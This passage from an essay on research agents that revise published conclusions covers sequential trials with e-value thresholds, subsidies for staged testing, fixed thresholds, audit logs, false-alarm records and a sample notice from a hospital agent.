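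These contracts depend on honest data and reward only evidence that a product works. An operator that gains from an earlier positive finding would still have no reason to announce that the finding no longer holds.

It is possible to get useful findings sooner without lowering the threshold. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a regulator that fixes an e-value threshold in advance and offers to repay part of the trial costs if the product wins approval. The developer updates its beliefs after each trial and decides whether to continue.

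In one simulation, an antibiotic succeeded in 65% of patients, against a required 50%. The developer expected $240 million in sales and could run up to four trials of 200 patients each. Four full trials would cost about $248 million, so the developer had good reason to stop if early results were poor. With a benefit to society of $2 billion, the best subsidy was 10.8% of costs. This subsidy raised social utility by about 5.5% and made the developer about 22% less likely to give up.

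Testing in stages made a bigger difference. In simulations of an effective drug, it raised social utility by 50–60% compared with a single unsubsidised trial of up to 800 patients, and by more than 35% compared with a single trial that had the best possible subsidy. In the model, society gains from any approval, even of a useless drug, so only the 5% error limit guards against false approvals. Someone who maximised this measure of social utility and also controlled the threshold would have a reason to lower the threshold.

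### Fixed thresholds, logs and audits

Fixing the thresholds in advance stops an operator from raising them after seeing an unwelcome result. The vaccine analysts had set their 1% rule beforehand, so the signal counted even though officials doubted it. But an operator can still choose a biased threshold at the start or reword the question later. The people who bear the consequences, such as patients and hospitals, should help decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed change. If the operator changes a threshold, it should publish the new one before it next checks the evidence.

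Readers also need to be able to tell whether the agent is silent because nothing changed or because someone blocked a notice. For this, the agent needs to log every look, including what it believed at the time, any change it didn't announce, and why. Cochrane's status table partly serves this purpose for human reviews. With 1,000 conclusions and monthly looks, the log would gain 12,000 entries a year, so few readers would follow it, but auditors could search it. The operator could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the log with an outside body each month, which would make later edits detectable, but not entries left out from the start.

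Outside auditors should not rely on random samples alone. In the example with 1,000 conclusions, the agent is silent about 935, four of which have really changed. A random sample of 100 of those 935 has only about a 36% chance of including any of the four. Auditors will usually find more unannounced changes by starting with conclusions that came close to the threshold, notices that a reviewer blocked, and changes that would cost the operator money.

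An auditor could also test the reviewers by slipping false notices into the approval queue. If a reviewer approves eight out of ten, the approval step is stopping few false notices. LIGO and Virgo ran a similar test in September 2010, when a small team secretly added a fake signal to the data. The other scientists knew this might happen but not when, and they analysed the signal and drafted a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was fake.

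A published record of false alarms would help readers decide how seriously to take the next notice. In response to a question about what percentage of signals turn out not to matter, the CDC and FDA document on the US vaccine-safety system says only that many don't indicate a real risk. A research agent should publish how many notices it has issued, confirmed and withdrawn, and how many are still open past their deadline. Without the count of overdue notices, an operator could keep a clean record by never withdrawing anything. The record should also include missed changes and delays, since an agent that never announces anything has no false alarms. Early records will be imprecise. If two of the first ten notices were false, the true rate of false alarms could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

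The log matters most of these, because auditors can't check a fixed threshold or a false-alarm record without it.

### What a good notice contains

A notice should give the old and new conclusions, what caused the change, how strong the evidence is, who checked it, and what would reverse it. The January 2023 notice did a good job of reporting the other systems that officials had checked, but it described the strength of the evidence only in words. It also didn't state what result would settle the question, although the accompanying answers listed the checks planned by mid-February.

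Suppose the hospital agent reaches its threshold after 150 pairs, with the treated patient leaving first in 90 of them. Its notice could read:

> **We have changed our conclusion from "no clear benefit" to "works"** because we have added 50 pairs of patients since our last full report. Our methods have not changed. The treated patient left first in 90 of 150 pairs (60%). The e-value is 20.5, just above our threshold of 20. If one of those 90 pairs was entered the wrong way round, the e-value would be 13.7 and we would not yet have made this announcement. We put the chance that the benefit is large enough to matter (a true rate of at least 55%) at about 89%, assuming every rate was equally likely at the start. We do not know how many hours the treatment saves. A statistician from outside the team reran the analysis, and a doctor compared 30 of the 150 records with the originals. Nobody has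 checked the other 120. We will withdraw this conclusion if the treated patient leaves first in 40 or fewer of the next 100 pairs.

The last sentence may make the announcement less persuasive, but a hospital that reads it will know that someone should check the other 120 records before the hospital buys anything.
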